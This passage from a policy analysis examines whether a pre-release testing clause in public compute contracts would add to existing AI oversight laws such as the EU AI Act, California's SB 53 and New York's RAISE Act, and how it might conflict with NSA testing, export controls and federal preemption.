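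The June order requires no permission, as the official said, but OpenAI had changed its release because officials asked it to, two weeks after the same government had forced Anthropic's models offline. Transformer describes the institute as peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. That is consistent with Axios' account if the institute ran the tests and other officials made the decisions.

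Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan called this an improvised licensing regime, with no published criteria and no appeal. Both developers also wanted something more predictable. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process".

### What a contract would still add

The table sets the draft clause beside duties and powers that governments have already used.

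| Instrument | Duty on testing | Whom it reaches | Penalty | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer tests its own models; signatories also use outside evaluators; Commission can inspect | Developers of systemic-risk models on the EU market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model | Years for the Act, less for the Code |
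| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model | Mainly large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation | When the legislature amends it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | When the legislature amends it |
| Defense Production Act order, 2024–25 | Report own test results | Developers of the largest models | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | A president ended it in a day |
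| Purchasing condition | Whatever the agency writes | Companies that sell to the government | Lost sales, other contract remedies | With the next contract |
| Export-control letter | None | The company that receives it | Prosecution for disobeying it | The same day |
| Draft testing clause | Give the institute working and reduced-safeguard versions 20 business days before release | Developers that train on the state's compute | Lost compute, repayment, compensation | When both sides agree, or at the next contract |

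Unlike statutes, procurement rules and export controls, a testing clause in a compute contract would entitle an institute to a fixed period of access to every covered model before release. The clause would add the most in Britain, where the institute has no regulatory powers of its own and Parliament has not given it this right.

In the United States, the clause would matter most for small developers. A start-up with $20 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties of SB 53, and officials are unlikely to contact it before a launch. Yet it might use public chips to retrain a downloadable model on biological data. A testing clause could let the institute test that model without a new law from Congress.

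A compute contract would add less for the leading developers. Most of them have signed the European Code, so they already need outside evaluators for many new models. After June 2026, they also have strong reasons not to refuse the American institute. They might still value the state's obligations under the contract, particularly the deadlines for testers. They would probably most want a promise that the government won't block a model that has passed its tests. An energy department could not safely make that promise, because courts are reluctant to let one agency bargain away another's powers.

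### Duplicate tests and conflicting duties

A developer that signs both the Code and a testing clause could pay for two sets of outside tests on one model. The contract could avoid this by letting the institute's test count towards the Code, if the institute meets the Code's standards for evaluators. The developer would then need permission to put the findings in its report to the AI Office. That would be difficult if the institute had worked in a classified setting, which is another reason to require an unclassified version of the findings.

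If Congress passed the American AI Security Act, the NSA and the institute might both ask to test the same model. The institute's 20 business days are about 28 calendar days, so both could test at the same time within the NSA's 30 days. But the draft clause lets a developer release its model once the testing window closes, while the bill would generally require the developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations first. The statute would prevail, so the contract should say that it doesn't permit the release of a model when the law prohibits it.

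Export controls could cause a worse conflict. Suppose Anthropic had trained Fable on British public compute and owed the British institute 20 days with the next version, starting on 15 June 2026. The American letter treated remote use by any foreign national as an export, so Anthropic would have needed an American licence to honour the contract. Without one, it would have had to break either the contract or American law. If a foreign order blocks a test, the British contract should excuse the delay and extend the testing window.

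Federal preemption could also be a problem for state governments. California could put a testing clause in its contracts with users of CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from the two representatives behind the Act, which would have overridden state rules for three years. Trahan now wants a version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast.

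Even the original version might not apply to a contract. American courts often treat a state differently when it buys or sells like a private business than when it regulates. In a 1993 case about the clean-up of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court let a state agency require a labour agreement on its own construction project. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was punishing them for conduct unrelated to its purchases. By that reasoning, California would have a fair case for testing models trained on CalCompute, but a much weaker one for using a few public chips to demand tests of everything a developer makes.
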